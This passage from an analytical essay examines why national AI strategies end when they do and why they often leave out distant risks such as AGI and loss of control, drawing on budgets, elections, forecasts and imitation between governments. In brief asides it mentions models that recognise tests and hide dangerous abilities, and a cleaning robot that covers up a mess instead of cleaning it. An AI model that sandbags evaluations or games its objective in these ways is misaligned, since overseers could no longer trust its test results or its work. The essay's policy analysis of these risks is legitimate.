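This test has three limitations. Kraus chose examples that illustrate a retreat, and most of them are summits, communiqués and institutions, so they provide little evidence about national strategies. Governments also take time to revise a strategy, so a plan published in 2025 may reflect what officials believed in 2023. Finally, not everybody accepts the shorter forecasts. An official who relied on the 2023 survey would still have expected AGI 17 years after the end of a plan for 2030, outside its horizon. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly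 plausible, but argued that the uncertainty was large enough to justify sustained attention.

The third reason is the most serious, because the theory depends on when officials expect a harm, and forecasters' beliefs are only a rough guide to that. But by 2025 AGI had moved "from speculation to the centre of political debate", according to RAND and the Centre for Future Generations' *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (2025). A government that thinks AGI may come soon can respond by promoting AI faster instead of preparing for the dangers, particularly if it fears that a rival will develop AGI first.

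### Whether a country builds advanced AI

Countries that develop the most capable AI might have more reason to worry about losing control of it. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, mentioned AGI in its 2021 strategy. African countries mostly use AI built elsewhere, and Iluobe and Selvan cite an estimate that the continent produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine learning and large language models. African governments may reasonably see the behaviour of advanced models as a problem for the American and Chinese companies that build them.

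This explanation accounts better for which types of risk a strategy covers than for how much it covers. It makes sense that the strategy of Kenya, which buys AI, addresses platform power and foreign control of data, and that the plan of the United States, which builds AI, funds research on controlling AI systems. But Nigeria and Morocco got the highest safety ratings in Africa without building frontier AI, and the United States, the leading builder, has no thorough plan for it. RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* finds that Americans are giving relatively little attention to a comprehensive national strategy, and that plans focused on AI technology do not fully consider the challenge of AGI or superintelligence.

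### Administrative capacity

A government with few specialists may leave risks out of its AI strategy because it has no means of addressing them. Iluobe and Selvan describe a version of this argument in which AI safety is a luxury good, and countries short of doctors, schools and electricity use their limited capacity on those before thinking about advanced AI. They see some merit in this argument but consider it incomplete, because disinformation, surveillance and job losses already affect African countries, which therefore can't put off safety until they are richer. They also cite research showing that large technology companies influence which AI issues governments prioritize.

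Iluobe and Selvan's ratings offer a rough check on the argument. They judged whether each strategy had specific institutions, monitoring and means of implementation, and gave all 14 except Mauritania's the top rating of "substantive". Egypt, Benin and Senegal wrote detailed strategies with low safety ratings, while Nigeria's detailed strategy had a high safety rating and a formal framework for assessing risks. The ability to write a detailed plan therefore doesn't explain the difference in safety ratings, though the ability to carry one out still might. Iluobe and Selvan suspect that governments' language on safety already exceeds what their institutions can deliver.

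They also point out that structural risks are hard to govern even for a ministry with enough staff. Growing dependence on a few companies, for example, has no obvious victim, and it is difficult to say which official should do what about it. By contrast, a deepfake of a politician has a victim who complains, and an existing regulator can take up the case. A longer horizon wouldn't make structural risks any easier to turn into policy.

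### Political priorities

Politics explains the sudden changes better than the planning horizon does. Kraus attributes the 2025 retreat mainly to the Trump administration, which feared regulation would hold back American companies, and also to competition with China, lobbying and AI's growing commercial success.

France had already changed its position before Trump's election. It first proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then about 18 months later joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, investors put 105 million euros into Mistral, a new French AI company. One of its founders, a former digital minister, argued publicly that strict rules could kill the company. France's economic interests had changed over those 18 months, while the government's view of how far ahead to plan probably changed little.

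The same explanation fits the African strategies. Iluobe and Selvan found that governments see AI first as a way to catch up economically. Once they have defined it as an opportunity, risks can look like obstacles. Nigeria wants AI to help it become a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. But both countries did better than average on safety, and all 14 strategies got the same high rating for development, so an emphasis on growth can't alone explain the differences between them.

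### Risks that governments handle elsewhere

An AI strategy may also leave out a risk because another document or institution deals with it. Faveri and Bhasin point out, for example, that Canada's Defence Industrial Strategy of February 2026 refers to AI throughout. If a government divides the work like this, as Britain also did in 2021, its AI strategy will cover fewer risks than the government plans for, and a longer horizon in the AI strategy would not change that.

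Some governments rely on specialised institutes to address AI risks. The mandate of South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, while its American counterpart focuses mainly on cyber security and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other governments use diplomacy, because no country can manage AGI alone. The G7 code of conduct, for example, was an international agreement that a researcher would have missed by reading only the members' national strategies.

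But the countries whose strategies cover structural risks least also have the least access to these channels. Iluobe and Selvan note that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Most of the others may have neither an institute nor a place in international discussions to make up for what their strategies leave out.

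## The case for and against setting distant risks aside

Governments sometimes leave distant risks out of their plans after deciding that those risks should not affect policy yet. The fullest official defence of this choice is *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science and technology policy across the US government. The White House released it in October 2016, near the end of Barack Obama's presidency. The report surveys the field and makes recommendations rather than setting a national AI strategy, but it spells out reasoning that strategies usually leave unstated.

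### The American argument of 2016

The council described how AI might improve itself until it far exceeded human intelligence and people could no longer control it. It judged that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". The argument has four premises, the last of which the council implied but did not state:

1. AGI is at least decades away.
2. In the near to medium term, the right policies are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears are justified.
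3. The best way to prepare for the speculative risks is to tackle the security, privacy and safety problems of existing AI, while funding research on more capable systems.
4. If AGI comes closer, officials will notice in time to change course.

Therefore, fears of superintelligence should not be the main driver of AI policy today.

MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* quoted a *Wired* interview in which Obama expressed the last premise. He thought it was prudent to look for signs that general intelligence was developing. If it took three to five decades, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to see it coming and work out what to do.

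MIRI, a research institute founded on worries about superintelligence, still called the council's report "very promising" because the council had recommended research on long-term risks. The council wanted the government to study these risks without basing policy on them, and British ministers took a similar position in 2021.

The council wrote that the right policies are "almost" the same whether or not fears about AGI are justified. The exceptions are measures that make sense only if the fears are justified. The reason for postponing those measures is that AGI is far off, so the forecast of when it will arrive matters.

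### How far away AGI was

Obama's science adviser and chief technology officer wrote in their covering letter that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years (by 2036). But the council also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040, only four years later.

In the survey reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Drawing a straight line between those two points is crude, but it gives about 41% by 2036, which is far from "very unlikely".

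The council had good reasons to treat the survey's results with caution. Only 170 of the 549 people invited had replied, and 72 of those had attended conferences on AGI, whose participants tend to believe in the goal. The 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI researchers gave 2050 as their median date for a 50% chance, which by the same method implies about a 28% chance by 2036. Müller and Bostrom also asked about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, a lower bar than the council's definition of AGI. Katja Grace's larger 2016 survey gave a later median date, 2057, on the most similar question, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

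"Decades" was therefore a reasonable central estimate in 2016, but the council wrote "at least decades", which means that even the earliest plausible date was decades away. Its own footnote gave the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away, and 2030 was 14 years off. Governments prepare for some risks before they are more likely than not, as they do for once-in-a-century floods.

The council also pointed to a long record of overly optimistic AI forecasts. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. A review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 found that most forecasters expected AGI within about 20 years. This record justifies doubt about confident early dates. However, the council also cited a finding that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips,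 which is equally a reason to doubt forecasts that AGI will not arrive for decades. Many forecasters have since moved their dates much closer, so a government could not simply reuse the premise that AGI is decades away.

### How much the right policies overlap

The claim that policy should be the same either way was well founded for technical research. In the public submissions that MIRI collected, people with opposite views of superintelligence asked for similar work. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford wanted research on supervising AI with little human feedback and on stopping it from exploiting badly specified goals. X, formerly part of Google, endorsed a list with the same two problems because solving them would improve ordinary products. One example was a cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of removing it. The main American association of AI researchers reported that most AI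 researchers doubted superintelligence was coming, but it still called safety research urgent.

The laws and institutions needed for present and distant risks overlap less. A privacy regulator can get better at its job without learning to test whether an AI system is hiding what it can do. Tackling present problems therefore builds only some of the capacity needed for later ones.

Even a few differences can be important. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and prevents $200 billion of damage if the fears are justified, but achieves nothing otherwise. A government that compares expected costs and benefits should adopt it if it thinks the probability that the fears are justified is above 0.5%. The council did not say which measures it excluded by writing "almost" or what they would cost, so readers can't check whether leaving them out was a small concession.

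Where the policies do overlap, the argument supports adopting them at once rather than doing little. The council recommended that industry keep the government informed about its progress. People on both sides of the debate now want the law to require developers to disclose far more.

### Seeing AGI coming

The council asked researchers what milestones would show that AGI was approaching, and got three kinds of answer. Some expected a single system to handle broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person could. Others expected one method to replace the separate methods then used for different applications. A third group looked for progress on "transfer learning", where a model trained to translate English into Spanish could draw on that training to write poetry in Russian.

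AI has passed two of these milestones within ten years. Language models routinely translate between many languages and write poetry in them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped to guide. It notes that most leading general-purpose models now use one design, the transformer, which has also improved image and speech recognition. The housecleaning robot is a harder test because leading systems have struggled to reason about physical space.

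The signs were visible, as Obama expected, but they came much sooner than his three to five decades, and governments did not consistently respond to them. Several turned away from AI safety in 2025, after both milestones had passed. The council had warned that monitoring would become harder if competition made companies more secretive. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have incentives to withhold important information, and that models more often distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities. A government also has to spot the danger early enough to build defences against it.

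### Uncertain forecasts

A different argument for a near-term focus is that nobody knows enough about distant AI risks to plan for them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. They write that an insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but there is no comparable record or precise model for AI catastrophe. Estimates of its probability are personal judgements and often differ by a factor of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

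The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from forecasters who expect much faster change, objects that risks governments already take seriously are also uncertain. Forecasters on one prediction site disagreed widely about the chance of a nuclear war before 2050, with a quarter putting it below 16% and a quarter above 40%. In early March 2020, some commentators dismissed a Covid-19 pandemic as too speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China. The AI Futures Project argues that people who are very uncertain about a danger should not act as if they were certain they were safe. It concedes that some scares come to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910.

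Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the beliefs behind them turned out to be wrong. They do not conclude that governments should ignore catastrophic risks, so the two positions are closer than they look. Their objection applies most to burdensome restrictions that rest on a single probability estimate, and least to inexpensive preparations that would be useful under many forecasts.

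"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives high priority to job losses, inequality, concentrated power and the decline of democracy. It argues that these risks are far more important than catastrophic misalignment if AI develops gradually, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Doubting forecasts of superintelligence is therefore no reason to leave slow-building risks out of a strategy.

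### Attention to present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates how algorithms affect people, argues that attention to speculative harm weakens accountability for harm today. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), objects to treating AGI as inevitable. It argues that once governments accept this, they ask how to make AGI safe and stop asking what kinds of AI society wants and who should develop them.

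Loi and colleagues also criticise the arithmetic that some advocates use to rank risks. If even a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by an almost unlimited number of future lives, it outweighs any present injustice. But the 1% comes from polling experts about something that has never happened, so the result is less rigorous than it looks. Loi and colleagues suspect that such calculations also favour simple causal chains. Human rights violations, for example, could weaken democracy, which could make countries worse at cooperating and so leave them unable to deal with an existential threat. That path is harder to model than an AI takeover, and the people who study extinction give it much less attention.

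They add that the focus on extinction suits AI companies, which keep their profits if AI stays controllable and have no use for them if it doesn't. Either way, the companies can fund safety research and look responsible without paying for the harm their products do now. As evidence of how much funding these ideas attract, they cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had directed to AI safety research.

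Loi and colleagues accept that work on present accountability and on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, and they do not dismiss long-term risks. They object to frameworks in which extinction always outranks everything else. But one funder's spending does not show that the same money would otherwise have gone to accountability. Governments can also retreat from both kinds of work at once, as Britain did when it renamed its AI institute.

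The criticism of arithmetic about trillions of future lives hardly applies to most of the risks that a national strategy might cover over 10 or 20 years, because officials can care about a disaster that could happen to people already alive without counting future lives. And if building AGI is a choice rather than inevitable, as AlgorithmWatch insists, a government has to discuss AGI to make that choice.

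### Development first

For poorer countries, the case for setting distant risks aside is partly moral. The Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu has said that Africa should not even be talking about AI while it lacks ordinary access to electricity. Others think AI could let countries skip stages of development, as mobile phones did, and Iluobe and Selvan see some evidence for this in healthcare, farming and finance. Either view can support treating AI safety as a luxury, at least when the danger might arise decades from now in an American or Chinese laboratory.

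Iluobe and Selvan reply that AI already does harm in Africa and that the supposed trade-off between safety and opportunity is "largely artificial". Badly governed AI would probably concentrate its benefits among people who are already well placed and leave the burdens to those least able to bear them. Countries that stay out of international discussions may also have to live with rules and safety tests designed for other conditions. They cite research showing that tests developed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African settings, where languages and infrastructure differ.

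Calling the trade-off between development and AI safety "largely artificial" goes too far, because an official who spends a month on AI safety can't spend it on schools. The argument for putting development first is strongest for loss of control over the most advanced systems, because a country that builds none of them can do little about that risk alone. It is much weaker for dependence on foreign suppliers, because the country's own purchases increase that dependence. A clause that lets a ministry take its data elsewhere costs little when officials first sign a contract, but years later they may be unable to get one.

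### Reasons to start early

Starting early matters most for measures that take years to build. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments would need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and design flexible legal powers. If governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, the best time to act will probably have passed. Winter and Bullock assume, without trying to prove it, that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the opposite forecast. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute piece defending their position, warns that governments must invest heavily in resilience now or be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

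The council itself heard from researchers that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to go from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If methods for controlling AGI took that long and had to be ready by 2040, work would have had to start by 2025. Having them ready by 2022, the date to which Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance, would have meant starting by 2007.

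Some early choices are also hard to reverse. Iluobe and Selvan warn that a country has fewer options once it has built its infrastructure and rules around particular technologies. But Winter and Bullock note that laws also tend to persist, even when they work badly, and they blame excessive regulation of nuclear power for lost clean energy and many early deaths from air pollution. The difficulty of reversing decisions is therefore a reason to keep options open, sometimes by regulating early and sometimes by waiting.

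The argument from distance does not apply to slow-building harm that has already begun. Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Early evidence suggested that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. Tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness. This evidence does not prove that the harm will become severe, but a government can start measuring it without forecasting anything.

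### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI's capabilities change quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Policymakers may entrench ineffective or harmful measures if they act early, but they may leave society exposed to AI's risks if they wait for conclusive evidence.

Winter and Bullock give examples of both mistakes. The US Congress passed a law on home audio recording in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. The International Energy Agency made the opposite mistake when it predicted for over a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

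Waiting may not produce clearer evidence of a risk. If models behave differently when they recognise a test, passing the test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. In 2025 several AI companies faced similar uncertainty when they could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards, which they could later relax if the fear proved unfounded.

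Governments can similarly choose measures that are easy to undo, or that produce evidence themselves. A duty to report incidents takes companies some time but shows officials whether incidents are becoming more frequent or more serious. Winter and Bullock would hold back on detailed rules and build the state's ability to regulate. They want governments to spend almost without limit on this, because even a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would be worth the money. Narayanan and Kapoor, like AlgorithmWatch, distrust this kind of calculation. A government that shares their distrust could still pay for inspectors and testing facilities on a smaller scale.

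### Where the two sides would choose differently

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with three forecasters from the AI Futures Project and the researcher Nicholas Carlini. The forecasters' median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The two sides nevertheless agreed on a long list of policies, which makes the joint essay a useful test of the council's claim that policy should be almost the same either way. The table combines that list with the disagreements Narayanan and Kapoor described in their own essay.

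| Measure | If AI develops gradually | If superintelligence could come soon |
|---|---|---|
| Require developers to disclose their safety measures | Yes | Yes |
| Have independent auditors evaluate advanced models | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Build technical expertise in government | Yes | Yes |
| Keep current AI from running critical systems on its own | Yes | Yes |
| Fund research on making AI follow human intentions | Yes, alongside other controls | Yes, as essential, because other controls may fail |
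| Limit who can build or obtain powerful AI, through licences or export controls | No | Possibly necessary |
| Encourage the open release of powerful models | Yes, with caution | Risky, because nobody can recall them |

The disagreements in the last two rows are hard to settle by compromise, because a defence against one danger can make the other worse. Letting only a few companies build powerful AI makes them easier for governments to monitor, but it also gives those companies more power and may leave many products dependent on the same few models. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this dependence with the early 2000s, when a single computer worm could spread across the world because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Releasing models openly spreads power more widely, but no one could control a dangerous model once it was released.

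The AI Futures Project says this exaggerates the conflict, since it does not want to ban open models while leaving company models alone. It calls Narayanan and Kapoor "75% allies" on policy. Where the two sides must choose, it wants governments to remember that AI may be the greatest challenge humanity has faced, while Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously promote competition and prepare to change course.

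A government whose strategy ends in 2030 could adopt every measure in the first six rows without predicting when AGI will arrive. It would need a view of the more distant future mainly to decide about licences, export controls and open models.

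## Why governments choose the windows they do

Governments seldom explain why an AI strategy ends in a particular year. Readers usually have to infer the reason from the budgets, elections and other targets of the time, and several explanations often fit the same date. The reason also affects which risks a strategy covers. A ministry that picks 2030 because its other targets end then can still write about AGI, while one that wants results before an election has a reason to leave out any protection whose benefits would come later.

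### Budgets

A government can announce a goal for any year, but it can usually promise money only as far ahead as its budget runs. Some finance ministries set departments' budgets for one year, others for three or four. Officials who write a strategy near the end of a budget period know their budget for only the next few months. They can schedule consultations and reviews in those months, but for later years they can offer little more than aims.

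Both British plans fit this pattern. Ministers published their ten-year AI strategy in September 2021, five weeks before a spending review that set departments' budgets for the three years to March 2025. They scheduled most of its actions for the next six months and promised detailed plans later that year, when they would know how much money they had. When the action plan followed in January 2025, departments had settled budgets only until March 2026, and most of the plan's dates fell in 2025.

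The next spending review, in June 2025, set day-to-day budgets to March 2029 and capital budgets, which pay for assets such as buildings and computers, to March 2030. Governments often plan capital spending further ahead than salaries. That may be why the latest dated commitment in the British plan is for supercomputers, though it runs a year past the capital budgets. The British government did not give its budget cycle as the reason for any of these dates. Many of the 2025 deadlines were for progress reports, which cost little, so ministers may have chosen those dates just to look prompt.

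Budgets can't set the length of every plan, because many strategies have no budget. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed governments about their national digital strategies, which cover digital policy as a whole. *Digital priorities, policies and governance* (2024) reports that 47% of governments had allocated no budget to their strategy, 45% had a dedicated budget and 8% had repurposed other money. Eleven governments had a multi-year budget and nine had an annual one. If AI strategies are similar, many of them extend years beyond any funding the government has promised.

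Tight budgets can also affect which protections governments keep. Ogami (2024) reviewed 57 studies of when democracies invest for the long term in *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism*. One of the studies found that when rich countries cut their deficits, infrastructure and research lost part of their share of spending, while education and childcare held up better because they bring benefits sooner. Facilities for testing AI models and research on controlling them look more like the first group, but nobody appears to have checked whether governments cut them first.

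Budget cycles limit what a government does about a slow-building risk more than what it says about it. British ministers could write about AGI in 2021 without any money for it. A protection that takes six years to build is harder, because a minister with a three-year budget can pay for only the first half and has to hope a successor will pay for the rest.

### The year 2030

In September 2015, United Nations members adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals, on subjects from poverty to clean water, with a deadline of 2030. The European Union later chose the same year for its digital targets, which include getting 75% of companies to use cloud computing, AI or big data. Kenya, Egypt, Qatar and Saudi Arabia each have a national development plan called Vision 2030.

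An official drafting an AI strategy in one of these countries has good administrative reasons to choose 2030 as well. Other ministries already collect statistics and write reports for that year, and matching dates make it easier to present AI as a way of meeting existing goals. Kenya's and Egypt's AI strategies both run from 2025 to 2030, and Saudi Arabia's data and AI strategy, launched in 2020, also aims for 2030.

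The target dates in China's AI policies follow its five-year plans. The three stages of the 2017 AI plan end in 2020, 2025 and 2030, the same years as the five-year plans. The 2025 AI Plus policy has goals for 2030 and 2035, when the current five-year plan and the next one end, but also for 2027, which is not the end of a five-year plan.

China's choice of 2035 is one of the few that a government has come close to explaining. The Communist Party decided in October 2017 that the country should basically achieve socialist modernisation by 2035, and eight years later the State Council linked its AI goal for 2035 to that aim.

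Several governments apparently picked a target year that was already in use, so the length of each plan depended on when they published it. Five of the seven Chinese, British and Canadian plans have a goal for 2030, and so do Russia's 2019 strategy and Kenya's 2025 strategy. If these governments had all wanted ten-year plans, strategies published between 2017 and 2026 would end at various dates from 2027 to 2036. The evidence is only suggestive because it covers so few countries.

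An AI strategy can take its end date from another plan and still cover any risk, though as the date approaches, less time remains for protections with long lead times. Borrowing the plan's goals can narrow the coverage more. A government that writes its AI strategy to serve a national growth plan will tend to judge each topic by what it adds to growth. The concentration of power adds nothing by that measure, so the strategy will tend to neglect it even if the growth plan is extended to 2040.

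### What voters reward

The electoral explanation for short plans is that politicians want benefits that voters will notice before the next election. A politician with a four-year term has little electoral reason to spend money now on a protection that prevents harm in 12 years.

The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters in the United States. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, alongside disaster damage and federal spending in the three years before each one. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so a county's permanent features, such as being on a hurricane coast, could not produce the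 result.

Voters rewarded spending on disaster relief, and an increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county raised the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.8 percentage points. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle. They put the long-run benefit at about $15 per dollar, assuming a 4% interest rate and defences that lose 6% of their value a year. The federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

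Healy and Malhotra tested whether this happens because voters can't see past the next election, and found little support for that explanation. Relief in the final year before an election won about as many votes as relief over three years. Voters also failed to reward preparedness projects that a president had started and finished within one term. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, while spending on shared needs such as clearing debris had no clear effect. Healy and Malhotra call voters "myopic" because voters are unwilling to pay before a disaster has happened, however soon the benefit would come.

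If voters treat AI as they treat floods and hurricanes, a longer strategy would not make protection more popular. A minister who funds the testing of AI models gives voters no direct payment, whether the plan runs for five years or 15. The comparison is uncertain, however, because many AI harms are unfamiliar, unlike those disasters.

In a later study, *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute that voters are indifferent to prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and asked whether the government should put disaster prevention or relief first. 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. People may give this answer in a survey because it sounds responsible, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed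 about as often as other measures.

Both findings can be true if voters want prevention but seldom hear about it. Relief follows an event already in the news, but few journalists report on a levee that held. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention. If so, politicians would neglect prevention because they misjudge voters, and better publicity for prevention might help more than a later end date for strategies.

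Public attention can also fade quickly after a disaster. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding, according to polls that Healy and Malhotra cite. By mid-2008 only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but hardly enough to explain so large a drop. British ministers' new interest in loss of control after the AI incidents of 2026 could fade in the same way.

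The evidence is mixed on whether an approaching election makes politicians more short-sighted. Democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years, according to one study in Ogami's review. But members of the US House of Representatives are more likely to vote for environmental measures before an election, and a Canadian study found no sign that local politicians became more reluctant to invest in infrastructure.

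### When governments accept costs now

Governments sometimes make sacrifices now for gains decades later. In *Governing for the long term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs compared pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States to investigate when this happens. Pensions are a good test because a government that wants its scheme to be solvent in 40 years may have to raise contributions or cut benefits today.

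*Governing for the Future* (Boston, 2014), a paper on long-term policymaking, summarises the three conditions that Jacobs found. The governing party must be safe enough to survive losing some votes. Political leaders must broadly agree that the policy will bring long-term benefits and is unlikely to fail. The organised groups that would bear the cost must find the investment attractive enough compared with their other options, such as shifting the cost to others.

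The second condition is especially hard to meet for AI. Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, and even people who agree on the danger disagree about whether licences or open competition would reduce it. By contrast, governments can estimate how many pensioners they will have in 30 years. Extending an AI strategy from five years to 20 would make agreement harder, because leaders would have to rely on even less certain forecasts.

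Organised opposition is also a problem. AI companies would bear much of the cost of stricter testing, and they are few, wealthy and easy to organise, while the people who would benefit are scattered and may not know they are at risk. Ogami reports that governments invest more for the long term where they routinely bring employers, unions and other groups into policymaking, partly because this lets them negotiate compensation for those who lose out.

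The British government elected in July 2024 met the first condition, with one of the largest majorities in modern British history and up to five years before the next election. Six months later, it still set a first date within the year for most of Clifford's recommendations. Electoral safety alone evidently did not produce a long action window, although the government agreed to set out a ten-year roadmap for computing.

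### Plans replaced after an election

Elections can also shorten a plan's life after publication. Britain's ten-year strategy of September 2021 was the government's main AI plan for three years and four months. The Labour government commissioned Clifford's review within weeks of taking office and published its own plan in January 2025.

American policy has changed even more abruptly. Joe Biden issued a long executive order on AI in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. That week Trump gave officials 180 days to write a new action plan, which the White House published in July. Kraus says that several international efforts led by the Biden administration also lost priority or gradually ended. Under Biden, the United States had introduced the first major UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which 193 countries supported.

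A new government can widen coverage of risks as well as narrow it. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump's first administration had no such requirement, and Trump removed Biden's when he returned to office in 2025. Neither change was related to a planning horizon, and a 20-year strategy would have been just as easy to revoke.

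The prospect of being replaced may still discourage detailed long-term planning. A minister has little reason to schedule work for year eight if the opposition is likely to cancel it in year four. Ogami notes that this argument is plausible but that its proponent offered no substantive evidence. Some indirect support comes from Sweden, where local politicians who saw little risk of reversal were less likely to think that long-term investment would lose them votes.

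A short-lived plan is weak evidence of electoral pressure, because governments also replace plans without losing an election. Canada's Liberals adopted the country's first AI strategy in 2017, updated it in 2022 and published a new one in 2026, and they were in power throughout. Singapore replaced its 2019 strategy in 2023 and updated the new one in 2026, under a party that has governed since 1959.

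### States without competitive elections

Governments that face no real risk of losing an election generally choose dates near 2030 too, so elections are probably not the main reason for those dates. The United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, launched an AI strategy in 2017 that runs to 2031. Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, chose 2030, and so did two one-party states, China in 2017 and Vietnam in 2021.

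These plans had horizons of nine to 14 years at publication. Britain's 2021 strategy had a ten-year horizon and Canada's an eight-year one, so the democracies' horizons were at most somewhat shorter. Governments clearly do not need elections to choose a date near 2030. Shared calendars explain the choice better, since they apply to monarchies, one-party states and democracies.

We can learn less about action windows from the comparison. China set targets for each of three stages, while Britain scheduled most of its actions within a year. Elections could be part of the reason, but officials in one-party states also have deadlines. The Chinese Communist Party changes much of its leadership at a congress every five years, and an official hoping for promotion may also prefer results that arrive in time for it.

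Freedom from elections did not lead China to cover a broader range of risks. British ministers had to face voters within a few years, yet their strategy discussed AGI as a danger and China's longer-term plan did not. A comparison of two countries can't settle whether elections keep distant risks out of AI strategies, but this one doesn't support that idea.

### Imitation

Governments read each other's strategies before they write their own, and international organisations and consultants spread ideas between countries. A government with little experience of AI can save months by adopting a format that others have used, including the length of the planning period.

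National strategies have similar goals. Of the 74 that Faveri and Bhasin coded, 61 aimed to build national capacity and 59 aimed to make the country a leader in AI. But these goals were common in every year from 2017, which suggests that the strategies were similar from the start, not that they grew more alike. The principles that governments adopted are better evidence of growing similarity. Explainability, meaning that people can understand how an AI system reached a result, and reliability both appeared notably more often after 2020.

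Similar strategies do not prove that governments copied each other. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), which studies governments' public lists of the AI systems they use, notes that similar documents may result from similar administrative problems, widely shared norms or a limited vocabulary for describing AI. Faveri and Bhasin likewise warn that analysts can mistake independent responses to the same events for influence. They did not record end dates, so nobody knows whether planning horizons have become more alike.

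It is hard to tell whether African governments copied their planning periods from one another or were already working to the same deadlines. In July 2024 the African Union adopted a continental AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, and the following year Kenya and Egypt published national strategies for the same period. Faveri and Bhasin found only two goals in African national strategies that the Union's strategy lacked, which suggests close contact between the drafters. But Kenya and Egypt already had their own Vision 2030 plans, and would probably have chosen 2030 anyway. Zambia, by contrast, planned only for 2024 to 2026, and Ghana for ten years.

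Copying another strategy's end date affects only the date, but copying its list of chapters could also narrow coverage, because the new strategy would leave out the same topics. A fairly small group of technologically advanced countries set the pattern between 2017 and 2019, when they concentrated on research funding, skills and broad ethical commitments, and few experts expected AGI soon. Copying could also widen coverage if governments chose a strategy with a strong chapter on advanced AI, such as the one Britain had from 2021.

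### The speed of the technology

Officials may also keep plans short because they reasonably expect them to go out of date. If the cyber tasks that AI models can reliably complete kept doubling in length every five months, the pace a British minister reported in September 2026, they would be about 150 times as long after three years and nearly 17 million times as long after ten. The second figure is useless as a forecast, but an official deciding which safety tests to run in 2036 has no better basis for the decision.

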